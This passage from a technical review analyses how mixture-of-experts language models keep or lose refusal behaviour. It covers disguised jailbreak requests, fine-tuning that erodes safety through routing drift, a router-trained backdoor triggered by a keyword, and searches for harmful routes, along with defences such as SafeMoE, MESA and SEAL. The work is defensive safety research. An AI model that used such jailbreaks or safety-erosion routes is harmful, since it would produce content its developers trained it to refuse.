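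These shares are rough because each set has only about 100 requests. At that size, a rate of 61% has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way, which alone would put the share for Set A anywhere from 8 to 45%. Some of the surviving gain may also come from the attention layers rather than the experts, since full fine-tuning changed both.

Forcing the old routing only for the prompt makes sense for studying refusal, because when models were run with fewer experts, the prompt and the first token largely determined whether they refused. But it doesn't show how the old routing would affect the rest of an answer, since Wang and colleagues found that the experts a model uses for a prompt don't predict the ones it uses while writing.

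Liang and colleagues also measured how far each kind of training had shifted OLMoE's routing of the disguised requests.

| Disguised requests | Divergence from original routing, full fine-tuning | Divergence, RASA | Use of jailbreak-activated experts, full fine-tuning | Use, RASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.033 | 0.006 | −18% | −6% |
| Set B | 0.054 | 0.006 | −15% | −5% |
| Set C | 0.022 | 0.004 | −16% | −5% |

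Full fine-tuning shifted the routing five to nine times as far as RASA did, but the disguised requests still used the jailbreak-activated experts at least 82% as often as before. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that training diverts harmful requests away from uncorrected experts. Either the shift affects a few decisive tokens, or the loss of safety under the old routing has another cause.

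### Old routes with new experts

One possible cause is that the restored model combines old routes with fine-tuned experts that were never trained together. During full fine-tuning, the experts adapt to the tokens they receive and to the other experts that process the same tokens. Forcing the old routes sends some experts tokens they weren't tuned on and combines them with different experts, which could disrupt a newly learned refusal even if it resided entirely in the experts.

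RASA isn't a neutral comparison, because it trains its experts with the router frozen and then pulls the routing of disguised requests towards that of plain ones. Its experts therefore learned to refuse on routes close to the original ones. They should tolerate the restored routing better, whether or not full fine-tuning relies on a shortcut.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, found some evidence that a model performs worse when tokens are routed differently in testing than in training. They fine-tuned Moonlight-16B while forcing every token in a prompt or answer through the experts that the base model favoured for that prompt or answer as a whole, then let the router choose freely during testing. After mathematics training, the average score on nine benchmarks was 24.1% with forced routing and 28.4% when they only nudged the router towards the same experts. After coding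 training, the scores were 31.5% and 39.7%. The mismatch may not explain the whole difference, because forced routing also prevented the model from choosing experts token by token during training.

Changing the routing can also weaken refusal without any training. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found this in OLMoE when they replaced only the lowest-ranked selected expert with the next-ranked one. Some of the 38 to 46 points that OLMoE lost under restored routing could come from this general sensitivity to routing changes.

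New weights can work with old routes if the weights haven't changed too much since those routes were used. In reinforcement learning, engineers sometimes record which experts a model used while writing a response and force it to use the same ones when they update it on that response. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that this replay was critical for an existing training algorithm to converge on an MoE model. But those routes are only a few updates old, while the restoration test reverses the routing changes of an entire fine-tuning run.

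### The damage from full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning is an extreme form of safety training. The table compares three versions of OLMoE that were trained to refuse by updating only the experts RASA selected, only the same number of randomly chosen experts, or all the weights. The original model had an over-refusal rate of 17% and solved 62% of the school mathematics problems.

| Training requests | Over-refusal: RASA | Random experts | All weights | Mathematics: RASA | Random experts | All weights |
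|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 12% | 34% | 72% | 66% | 73% | 19% |
| Set B | 12% | 84% | 100% | 64% | 54% | 1% |
| Set C | 24% | 93% | 74% | 64% | 72% | 37% |

The model fully fine-tuned on Set B declined every harmless question and could solve almost no mathematics problems, probably because its training examples were all refusals. Its perfect score on disguised harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that it recognized the harm. Developers usually mix refusals with helpful answers, and a model trained that way might depend on routing more or less than this one does.

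Training with RASA on all three kinds of disguised requests raised over-refusal from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. General scores held steady or rose slightly, but Liang and colleagues don't interpret the rise as a real gain in ability.

Another experiment, which didn't force routes, supports the claim that full fine-tuning is brittle. It used an automated search to find wording that would make OLMoE comply while avoiding the experts that RASA had retrained. The search succeeded on 85% of requests with the original model, 60% with the fully fine-tuned one and 12% with RASA. The fully fine-tuned model had seemed to refuse nearly everything, but it could still be made to answer. However, the search rewarded compliance as well as avoidance, so its success doesn't prove that the new routes caused the harmful answers.

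### Controls that would separate the two

The restoration test combines new weights with old routes. An obvious addition is the reverse combination, in which the original model runs along the fine-tuned model's routes. If the contributions of routing and weights simply added up, this model's harmless-response rate should be the original rate plus the amount lost in the restoration test:

| Disguised requests | Original rate | Lost with the old routing | Expected rate, original model on new routes |
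|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 47% | 38 points | 85% |
| Set B | 10% | 46 points | 56% |
| Set C | 24% | 45 points | 69% |

Rates near those in the last column would be strong evidence for the shortcut. If the rates stayed near the original ones, the new routes would have little or no effect without the new weights, and disruption would better explain the collapse.

The experimenters could also force the fine-tuned model onto unfamiliar routes unrelated to its earlier unsafe behaviour. They might take these from a copy of OLMoE fine-tuned on harmless text, chosen so that its routes differ from the safety-trained model's as much as the original routes do. If refusal collapsed as far as it did under the original routes, it would be sensitive to any large change in routing. They could also test mathematics and harmless requests under the restored routes, since a shortcut specific to safety should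 leave those scores mostly unchanged.

A fair comparison with RASA requires training both models under the same conditions. One version of full fine-tuning could keep every token on its original route throughout training. Freezing the router wouldn't be enough, because the hidden states it receives would still change. If a model trained with fixed routes learned to refuse as well as one trained with ordinary full fine-tuning, without more over-refusal, the model wouldn't need new routes to become safe.

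### Moving the experts' weights between models

Liang and colleagues also swapped expert weights between the original OLMoE and the RASA-trained one, without changing the routers' weights. Restoring the original weights in the selected experts cut the trained model's harmless-response rate from 100% to 31%. Copying the retrained experts into the original model raised its rate from 10% to 74%, or 71% of the difference between the two models. Refusal can evidently reside in the experts, as most of it does after RASA training.

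A control experiment restored the original weights of an equal number of random experts, and the rate fell only to 92%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because RASA leaves most experts untouched, and restoring those experts changes nothing. The result mostly confirms that RASA stored the refusal in the experts it trained.

A more informative control is to train random experts from the start. Liang and colleagues found that this worked just as well on the kind of disguise used in training. In OLMoE it also transferred better. After training on Set A, the version with random experts gave harmless responses to 96% of Set B and 84% of Set C, compared with 18% and 20% for RASA. But it also caused the heavy over-refusal shown in the table above.

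Liang and colleagues attribute the success of training random experts to another routing shortcut. It is at least as plausible that those experts learned to refuse almost anything, since the procedure froze the router while training them. If so, nearly any large group of experts can learn refusal, and the advantage of training the jailbreak-activated ones is that the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

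Leaving out one half of RASA supports the same conclusion. Without the router training, OLMoE still gave harmless responses to between 88 and 100% of requests like those it was trained on. Without the expert training, the rate was 18% on Set A and 8% on Set B, below the original model's 47% and 10%. However, the router's loss rewards only similar routing, not refusals, so a router trained directly on refusals might do better.

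The selected experts were concentrated in the early layers, which raises a doubt about what they respond to. During training on each kind of disguise, RASA selected between 234 and 265 different experts in OLMoE across successive batches, and 86 to 96% of them were in the first four of the model's 16 layers. Those four layers hold 256 experts, so RASA retrained at least roughly 80% of them. The top-ranked experts were spread evenly through the model only when Liang and colleagues averaged $\Delta$ over all batches.

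According to Wang and colleagues, a token's hidden state in early layers should depend more on the token itself than on its context. The batch-by-batch selection may therefore pick experts that respond to a disguise's odd wording, which would help explain why training on one disguise protected so poorly against another. However, the selected experts do seem to affect the answer. When Liang and colleagues ranked experts by their estimated influence on the output, 58 to 66% of the experts chosen by either method were chosen by both, compared with 7% expected by chance.

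### How a small routing shift can matter

*Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduced RASET, found that routing varies far more with a request's topic than with whether the model refuses it. But a routing shift that is small compared with the differences between topics could still determine whether the model refuses.

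Averaging over all tokens can hide a routing change at a decisive one, such as the last prompt token, where the model computes the start of its answer. OLMoE selects eight experts in each of 16 layers, or 128 per token, so a 200-token prompt involves 25,600 selections. If training replaced all 128 selections at the last prompt token and none elsewhere, 99.5% of the selections would be unchanged.

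Overall usage figures miss even more routing changes, because opposite changes cancel. If one token switches from expert 5 to expert 9 and another does the reverse, both experts are used as often as before. The divergences in the routing table above compare overall usage, so the routes of individual tokens may have changed more than the divergences indicate.

The selection rule also means that a tiny change in scores can change which experts run, because the eighth-ranked expert runs and the ninth doesn't, even if their scores differ only in the fourth decimal place. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the expert choices of two programs running a 24-layer MoE model, one for training and one for inference. The programs chose different sets of experts in an average of 3.7 layers per token, and agreed in every layer for only 8% of tokens.

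The programs' outputs differed more when their routing disagreed. The standard deviation of the difference in next-token scores was 0.24 when all the layers agreed and 0.46 when at least seven disagreed. This is a correlation, and tokens with unstable routing may be unstable for other reasons as well. If the model was already about equally likely to refuse or comply, a difference of that size could change the first word of its response.

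Adjusting a router can change a model's behaviour even when all the experts stay the same. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) updated only the last layer's router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, which changed both models' success rates on competition mathematics. But in *Attention-Aware Routing* (2026), training only OLMoE's routers on about 220,000 examples changed each of six test scores by less than 0.7 points. Those examples came from data already used to fine-tune the model, so there may have been little left to learn. Neither study trained only the routers to refuse harmful requests, which would be the most direct way to measure how much safety routing alone can provide.

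### Routing from pretraining to reinforcement learning

If safety training works through routing, a model should route harmful requests differently after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning than it did after pretraining. Researchers have compared routing across these stages for ordinary text, mathematics and code, which gives a rough baseline for how much change is normal.

Routing settles early in pretraining. *OLMoE* (2024) compared the experts chosen for each token at several points in pretraining with those chosen at the end. After 1% of training, up to about 60% of each token's eight experts matched the final choice, against 12.5% expected by chance. After 40%, up to about 80% matched. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports that over 70% matched in most layers by the midpoint of training. In both papers, later layers tended to settle sooner.

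Fine-tuning can change which experts the router chooses for many tokens. After Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Moonlight-16B on 20,000 mathematics examples, tokens still went to only 47% of the experts that the base model would have used, or about three out of six. After fine-tuning on coding examples, the figure was 48%. Neither data set was about safety, so a large change in routing after safety training wouldn't by itself be a sign of a shortcut.

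The amount of change is also a poor guide to how well a model performs. Moonlight kept 48% of its experts after coding training with or without a soft pull towards the base model's routing, but its average score was 39.6% with the pull and 33.3% without it. The pull didn't help Qwen3-30B-A3B, where ordinary fine-tuning did as well or slightly better.

Reinforcement learning changes routing in small, frequent steps. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the experts used for the same response changed after each update. The changes don't necessarily accumulate, because an expert can drop out after one update and return after the next. Part of the 10% may also be numerical noise, which can make two programs give different results for the same input.

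*A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics by several methods. Over a whole training run, every method concentrated the routing on fewer experts, and reinforcement learning did so the most. Before this training, 27 of the model's 6,144 experts (0.44%) were never selected on the mathematics tests. After reinforcement learning, several times as many were unused.

These comparisons don't include harmful requests. OLMoE would be a good model to test with them, because its pretraining checkpoints, supervised fine-tuned version and final instruction-tuned version are all public. Researchers could run the same harmful requests through each version, along with harmless requests on the same topics, and see at which stage the model begins to route the two groups differently. If this happened only after the model had learned to refuse, the difference in routing would more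 likely be a consequence of refusal than its source.

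## How later fine-tuning moves the routing of harmful requests

Companies often fine-tune a safety-trained model again, for example to summarize conversations or write database queries. This can weaken refusal even when the new examples are harmless. In an MoE model, fine-tuning also causes routing drift, a change in how the router assigns the same requests to experts. If refusal depends on harmful requests reaching particular experts, drift could explain why the model stops refusing.

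### Two sources of drift

A router computes its scores as $r = Wh$, where $h$ is the token's hidden state and $W$ contains one row of weights per expert. Training can change both. If $W$ becomes $W + \Delta W$ and $h$ becomes $h + \Delta h$, the scores change by

$$\Delta r = \Delta W\,h \;+\; W\,\Delta h \;+\; \Delta W\,\Delta h.$$

The last term is the product of two changes, so it is negligible when training changes the model only slightly. The router term, $\Delta W\,h$, comes from training the router's weights. The hidden-state term, $W\,\Delta h$, comes from training the attention layers or earlier experts. Freezing the router removes the router term but leaves the hidden-state term.

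Suppose a layer selects one of two experts, with router rows (1, 0) for A and (0.6, 0.8) for B. A token with hidden state (1, 0.4) gives A a score of 1.00 and B a score of 0.92, so A runs. If training changes B's row to (0.7, 0.8), B scores 1.02 and runs instead. If training leaves both rows unchanged but moves the hidden state to (1, 0.55), B scores 1.04 and also runs instead of A.

Changing only the router can change a model's behaviour. In *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, researchers froze OLMoE's experts and trained its routers on contaminated data. The model then produced a target behaviour for about 99.8% of prompts containing a trigger, while maintaining its accuracy on clean prompts. Masking the expert most associated with the trigger in each layer lowered that rate. Even in this experiment, the hidden-state term matters after the first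 MoE layer, because a layer that uses different experts passes a different hidden state to the next one.

The softmax ignores any change that adds the same amount to every score, so only differences between the score changes affect routing. For small changes, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old routing $p$ and the new routing $p'$ is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p') \approx \tfrac12 \sum_i p_i\,(\Delta r_i - \overline{\Delta r})^2, \qquad \overline{\Delta r} = \sum_i p_i\,\Delta r_i.$$

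Doubling the changes in the scores therefore quadruples the drift. A change in the hidden state that raises all the scores equally causes no drift but can still change what the experts compute, so a model could lose its refusals without any drift. It could also keep refusing despite a lot of drift.

### Drift and harmful compliance during fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues measured drift as the KL divergence between the safety-trained and fine-tuned models' routing at the last token of a harmful request. That position also strongly affected refusal when Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran fewer experts.

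Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on two sets of 5,500 examples each. One contained ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The other combined 5,000 conversation summaries with 500 harmful requests and their answers. At intervals during training, the researchers measured drift and harmful compliance on JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and used Llama Guard 4 to judge compliance.

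Routing drift and harmful compliance grew throughout training on both sets, but compliance rose much less with the ordinary instructions than with the partly harmful set. Kim and colleagues found a strong, statistically significant correlation between drift and compliance across the models.

That correlation is weaker evidence of a causal link than its significance suggests. Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before it, so the measurements aren't independent. Anything else that grows steadily during training, such as the distance the weights have moved from their starting values, would probably correlate with compliance too. A better test would compare models trained for the same number of steps on the same data that had drifted by different amounts.

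In OLMoE, routing drift was largest in the upper layers. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because language models usually start to distinguish harmful content after their middle layers. A simpler explanation is that changes in the hidden states carry over from each layer to the next, so drift could grow with depth for any text. Measuring drift on harmless requests would help distinguish the two explanations, but Kim and colleagues report it only for harmful ones.

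### How SafeMoE limits drift

Kim and colleagues published their defence at the ICLR 2026 conference as *SafeMoE*. It adds a penalty, or regularizer, that pulls the routing of harmful requests back towards that of the safety-trained model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,l}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\sigma\!\left(r^{(l)}_{\text{aligned}}(x)/\tau\right)\Vert\;\sigma\!\left(r^{(l)}_{\text{tuned}}(x)/\tau\right)\right).$$

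The average is over 100 harmful requests $x$ and all layers $l$, and $\sigma$ is the softmax. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the penalty concentrates on the highest-scoring experts. With $\tau = 0.5$, routing probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, so a change in the first expert's probability affects the penalty more. Kim and colleagues chose the smallest $\tau$ that reduced accuracy on the new task by at most 1%.

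Computing the penalty at every training step would be slow, so SafeMoE alternates between two kinds of training.

1. Before fine-tuning, run the 100 harmful requests through the safety-trained model and store its router scores.
2. Fine-tune on the new task as usual.
3. Once per epoch (one pass through the training data), pause and train on the penalty alone, using each of the 100 requests once.
4. Return to the new task and repeat. The experiments used three epochs.

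The first three models in the table were trained on the mixture of summaries and harmful examples, and the other five were trained on 500 harmful examples alone. The last column gives the summary score for the first three and accuracy on a version of MMLU for the rest.

| Model | Harmful compliance before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With SafeMoE | Ability, ordinary fine-tuning → SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
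| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 5% | 49.3 → 48.9 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 0% | 50.4 → 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% | 52.0 → 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2% | 84% | 7% | 77.5 → 79.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% | 89.1 → 88.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% | 80.7 → 81.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% | 89.5 → 89.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% | 66.5 → 78.4 |

SafeMoE brought compliance with harmful requests close to its original level in all eight models. It was least effective when OLMoE learned to write database queries instead of summaries. In that case, compliance rose to 64% with ordinary fine-tuning and 17% with SafeMoE. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, SafeMoE kept compliance at 3 to 10% in the three smaller models, compared with 33 to 83% after ordinary fine-tuning.

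The method added about 17 seconds, or 2%, to a 13-minute fine-tuning run for OLMoE. The overhead was similar when Kim and colleagues updated all of the model's weights.

SafeMoE seems to do more than restore the old routing. It gave the experts that the safety-trained model favoured on harmful requests even higher probabilities than that model did. Qwen1.5-MoE and Llama 4 Scout also ended up complying with harmful requests less often than before fine-tuning. The two models may recognize harm better, or they may refuse more often in general. The SafeMoE paper didn't measure over-refusal, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

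### Whether drift causes the loss of refusal

In the main experiments, Kim and colleagues applied LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, only to the attention layers. In OLMoE, the added matrices had about a million parameters, or 0.015% of the model. The router and expert weights did not change, so all the drift came from the hidden-state term. Harmful compliance still rose from 0% to 62%.

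SafeMoE could therefore correct the routing only by also changing hidden states. To restore the old routing in OLMoE, training has to move the hidden state until the scores of the 64 experts in each layer differ by about as much as they did originally. This restores part of the model's internal representation, possibly including the refusal direction that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues studied. Refusal might return because of the restored representation, even if the choice of experts made little difference.

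The regularizer uses only the harmful requests and the stored scores, with no examples of refusals, so the fine-tuned OLMoE must have kept most of its ability to refuse, although fine-tuning had evidently suppressed it. This could happen if drift had diverted harmful requests away from experts that could still refuse, or if the refusal signal no longer reached those experts.

Updating all of OLMoE's weights gave a similar result: compliance was 58% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2% with SafeMoE. Kim and colleagues see this as confirmation that routing is central, since training on the harmful examples could also change the experts. However, SafeMoE's regularizer could also change the experts and the attention layers, so the experiment doesn't isolate routing.

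The other defences that Kim and colleagues tested provide some evidence against routing as the main cause. SafeDelta, which edits the weights after fine-tuning, lowered OLMoE's harmful compliance from 62% to 13%. Yet Kim and colleagues report that neither SafeDelta nor the other defences corrected the large routing drift in the upper layers. If so, SafeDelta restored most of OLMoE's refusals without restoring its original routing.

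Applying the regularizer to the upper half of OLMoE's layers worked about as well as applying it to all of them, and much better than applying it to the lower layers. But a penalty on the upper layers' routing also trains the attention layers below them, because those layers affect the hidden states that the upper routers receive. The comparison between layers therefore doesn't settle the matter either.

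A more direct test would keep the fine-tuned OLMoE's weights fixed and force it to use the experts that the safety-trained model selects for harmful requests, much as Liang and colleagues restored old routes after safety training. If harmful compliance fell from 62% to nearly zero, routing drift would be the likely cause. If it hardly changed, the altered hidden states would be a better explanation. Running the safety-trained model with the fine-tuned model's routes would also show whether routing drift alone makes it comply.

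SafeMoE's results also concern plain harmful requests, whereas Liang and colleagues studied disguised ones. The original OLMoE already complied with most of the disguised requests. Because SafeMoE uses the original model as its target, restoring the routing perfectly would presumably leave OLMoE about as vulnerable to them as it was originally. A poor result on disguised requests therefore wouldn't show that SafeMoE fails to preserve existing refusals.

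### Freezing the router

The LoRA experiments, which left the router's weights fixed, show that freezing the router during fine-tuning isn't a reliable defence, though it is a simpler precaution.

Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, tested router freezing on milder training data. They fine-tuned OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE-16B on LIMA, a small set of carefully written instructions and answers. In each half of training, they froze the experts, the router or nothing, and they tried all nine combinations. The table gives Llama Guard's harmfulness scores for OLMoE on three sets of prompts. Higher scores mean more harmful output.

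| Frozen during fine-tuning | Malicious prompts | CoNa prompts | Controversial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Router throughout | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Router in the second half only | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Experts throughout | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Freezing the router throughout made little difference. Qiu and colleagues prefer to train everything first and then freeze the router. This schedule gave OLMoE its lowest harm scores, averaged across Llama Guard and two other automatic judges, and its highest average accuracy on reasoning tests. But the differences are small, and the published safety results appear to contain errors. For example, three settings that changed the router's learning rate have exactly the same scores as three of the freezing schedules. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, Llama Guard found almost no harmful output under any schedule, so its results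 don't show which schedule is safest.

Freezing the router also left accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA unchanged, at 25.2% in OLMoE and 32.1% in DeepSeek-MoE-16B. Freezing the experts instead lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in each model.

Results from Qiu and colleagues suggest that ordinary instruction tuning does about the same harm whether or not the router is frozen. However, they didn't fine-tune on harmful examples or measure drift on harmful requests, and their results don't establish how much the routing moved in either case.

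### Spreading refusal over more experts

If drift is hard to prevent, a developer could try to make refusal depend less on any particular route. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects six of 64 experts in each layer. Suppose five of the 64 can produce a refusal, and drift is so severe that the router in effect selects at random. Then 60% of tokens would reach none of the five. With 20 such experts, only 9% of tokens would reach none. Real drift is rarely that severe, but the example shows why spreading refusal across more experts might help.

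Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, choose experts for safety training and teach the router to use them. They first rank the experts by how often the model uses them on a mixture of safety and general examples. An expert at percentile $f$, where 0 is the most used and 100 the least, gets a suitability score of

$$\Phi(f) = (f + \alpha)(100 - f)^2,$$

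and the cost of choosing it is $1/\Phi(f)$. Sun and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 20 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which makes experts around the 20th percentile the most suitable. The single most-used expert scores 78% as high as those, and one at the 90th percentile scores only 4% as high. The formula therefore excludes rarely used experts much more firmly than busy ones.

One of the two reasons Sun and colleagues give for avoiding rarely used experts is that the router needs a larger change to start using them. The KL divergence approximation above leads to a similar conclusion. If training changes one expert's score by $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new routing is about $\tfrac12 p(1-p)\delta^2$, where $p$ is the expert's original probability. Producing the same divergence takes a score change more than four times as large for an expert with a probability of 0.01 as for one with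 a probability of 0.25.

The other reason is that changing rarely used experts supposedly damages general ability more. Sun and colleagues derive a risk that grows without limit as an expert's use approaches zero, but their proof depends on assuming that the model's loss becomes sharply more sensitive to an expert's weights as the expert is used less.

The final choice of experts also takes account of how often the original model used each one. Sun and colleagues make this choice with optimal transport, a mathematical method for shifting probability from one distribution to another at the lowest cost. During training, the same method sets a routing target for each safety example:

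$$\pi_i \propto p_i\,e^{-C_i/\epsilon}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the original model's probability for expert $i$, $C_i$ is the expert's cost, and a larger $\epsilon$ keeps the target closer to the original routing. If three experts have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their costs multiply these by 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the target probabilities are about 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15 after rescaling to sum to 1. The cost is zero on general examples, so the target is the original routing. MESA trains the selected experts to give safe answers while training the router towards these targets.

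Sun and colleagues trained several partial versions to separate the router's contribution from that of the experts. The table shows the percentage of safe responses on two sets of jailbreaks, WildJailbreak and Strata, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Parts trained | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WildJailbreak | Strata | Mathematics | Qwen3-30B-A3B: WildJailbreak | Strata | Mathematics |
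|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.4 | 70.5 | 56.0 | 75.3 | 88.0 | 96.7 |
| Router only | 60.2 | 86.0 | 52.9 | 84.4 | 78.0 | 82.0 |
| Selected experts only | 76.2 | 88.5 | 51.5 | 92.1 | 97.5 | 36.7 |
| Selected experts and router | 83.1 | 96.0 | 61.0 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 49.2 |
| Full MESA | 90.9 | 95.0 | 66.1 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 96.4 |

Training only the router can make a model safer, but training only the selected experts produced larger gains on WildJailbreak. Router-only training achieved 35% of MESA's full gain in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 41% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, while expert-only training achieved 69% and 75%. On Strata, router-only training made Qwen3-30B-A3B less safe.

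The full method also preserved mathematical ability far better than training the experts and router without the routing targets, especially in Qwen3-30B-A3B. But under the full method, that model's scores still fell from 75.6% to 69.4% on MBPP+, a coding test, and from 54.0% to 49.5% on a graduate-level science test.

Small differences in the safety scores may be noise. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Sun and colleagues report 90.9% safe responses on WildJailbreak in their main results and 96.9% in a separate comparison of $\alpha$ values, though both results apparently use the same setting.

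To test whether MESA depends less on particular experts, Sun and colleagues disabled the five or ten experts that each model used most on safety prompts. MESA stayed safer than both the original model and a training method based on *SAFEx* in most of these tests. They also used an attack that searches for harmful routes token by token. It succeeded on 15.4% of requests against the *SAFEx*-based version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but on none against MESA or ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the whole model. Resisting this attack therefore doesn't require MESA's way of spreading refusal.

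Disabling experts at inference also differs from fine-tuning the model again, because later training can change the experts that MESA trained as well as the routes to them. Spreading refusal over more experts could protect against lost routes but still fail if the new training alters all of those experts.

### Training the experts that always run

Another option is to make refusal depend more on the shared experts, which process every token whatever the router selects. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) adds LoRA matrices to the shared experts of four models and trains these matrices by direct preference optimization on about 41,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The matrices make up at most 0.25% of each model's parameters. A second version, SEAL++, penalizes changes to the shared-expert neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts, so that training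 doesn't overwrite existing safety behaviour.

Meng and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 300 harmful examples. The table gives harmful compliance rates before and after this attack.

| Model | Plain requests: original | SEAL | SEAL++ | After harmful fine-tuning: original | SEAL | SEAL++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% | 15.6% | 13.1% | 86.9% | 74.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3% | 8.5% | 9.9% | 94.1% | 86.5% | 87.5% |
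| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 77.8% | 48.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 53.2% | 47.1% | 33.8% |

SEAL worked well on plain requests but gave much less protection against harmful fine-tuning. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, SEAL's advantage over the original model shrank from 53 points to 8. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage grew from 18 points to 29, but the model still answered nearly half of the harmful requests.

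These rates look much worse than SafeMoE's, but the two methods address different situations. SafeMoE operates during fine-tuning, so it suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and controls the training, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out when they fine-tune. SEAL changes the model before release, and Meng and colleagues tested it against an attacker who controls all later training.

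A shared expert always runs, so routing cannot skip it, but its output still depends on the hidden state it receives. If fine-tuning or a change in earlier routing alters that state, the shared expert may no longer make refusal more likely. The attack by Meng and colleagues could also change the shared experts directly.

Training the shared experts can itself cause routing drift, because their outputs become part of the hidden states that later routers receive. Meng and colleagues suggest this may explain an unexpected result in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. When they disabled neurons in the routed experts that respond to harmful prompts, the original model answered 5.9% of plain harmful requests, while SEAL answered 13.2% and SEAL++ answered 15.3%. They didn't measure the routing, so the explanation is untested. This model also has by far the smallest shared expert of the four models, which may have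 been too weak to compensate for the disabled neurons.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, Meng and colleagues compared training the shared expert with training about the same number of parameters in three routed experts. Training the shared expert reduced harmful compliance from 27.5% to 13.1%, training the routed experts reduced it to 22.2%, and training both reduced it to 8.2%. With neurons disabled in both kinds of expert, compliance was 4.8% for the model with both trained, 16.6% with only the shared expert trained, and 25.9% with only the routed experts trained.

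The 4.8% figure in *SEAL* comes from an experiment that trained routed experts and left the router unchanged, although the abstract describes it as the result of combining SEAL with a router-level defence. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well SEAL would work alongside a method such as SafeMoE. SEAL also can't help models without shared experts, including OLMoE, Mixtral, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B.

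### Drift after pruning

Pruning also changes routing, but none of these four training studies measured how pruning a safety-trained model changes how it routes harmful requests. Hyeon and Do compared expert selection before and after compression, but they didn't study harmful requests.

The drift measure that Kim and colleagues use would need a small change for this purpose. It becomes infinite if the original router gave any probability to an expert that no longer exists. Reversing the order of the two distributions solves this. In the first MoE layer, pruning hasn't yet changed the hidden state, so the router keeps the same relative preferences among the remaining experts. If the deleted experts held a share $m$ of the original probability, the reversed divergence in that layer is exactly

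$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{pruned}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{original}}) = -\ln(1-m).$$

With half the probability on deleted experts, this is 0.69. In later layers, the hidden-state term adds to the drift. Researchers could measure that term separately by comparing the pruned model's routing with the original model's routing restricted to the surviving experts, because any difference would come from changes in the hidden state.

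Researchers could make both measurements at the last token of harmful requests and of harmless requests on the same topics. If the router assigned more probability to deleted experts on harmful requests than on harmless ones, the calibration data probably undervalued the experts that harmful requests need. If the main difference was in the later layers' hidden states, a regularizer like SafeMoE's might help, with the original routing over the surviving experts as its target. To find out whether either kind of drift affects refusal, they would also have to compare compliance with harmful requests before and after correcting it.
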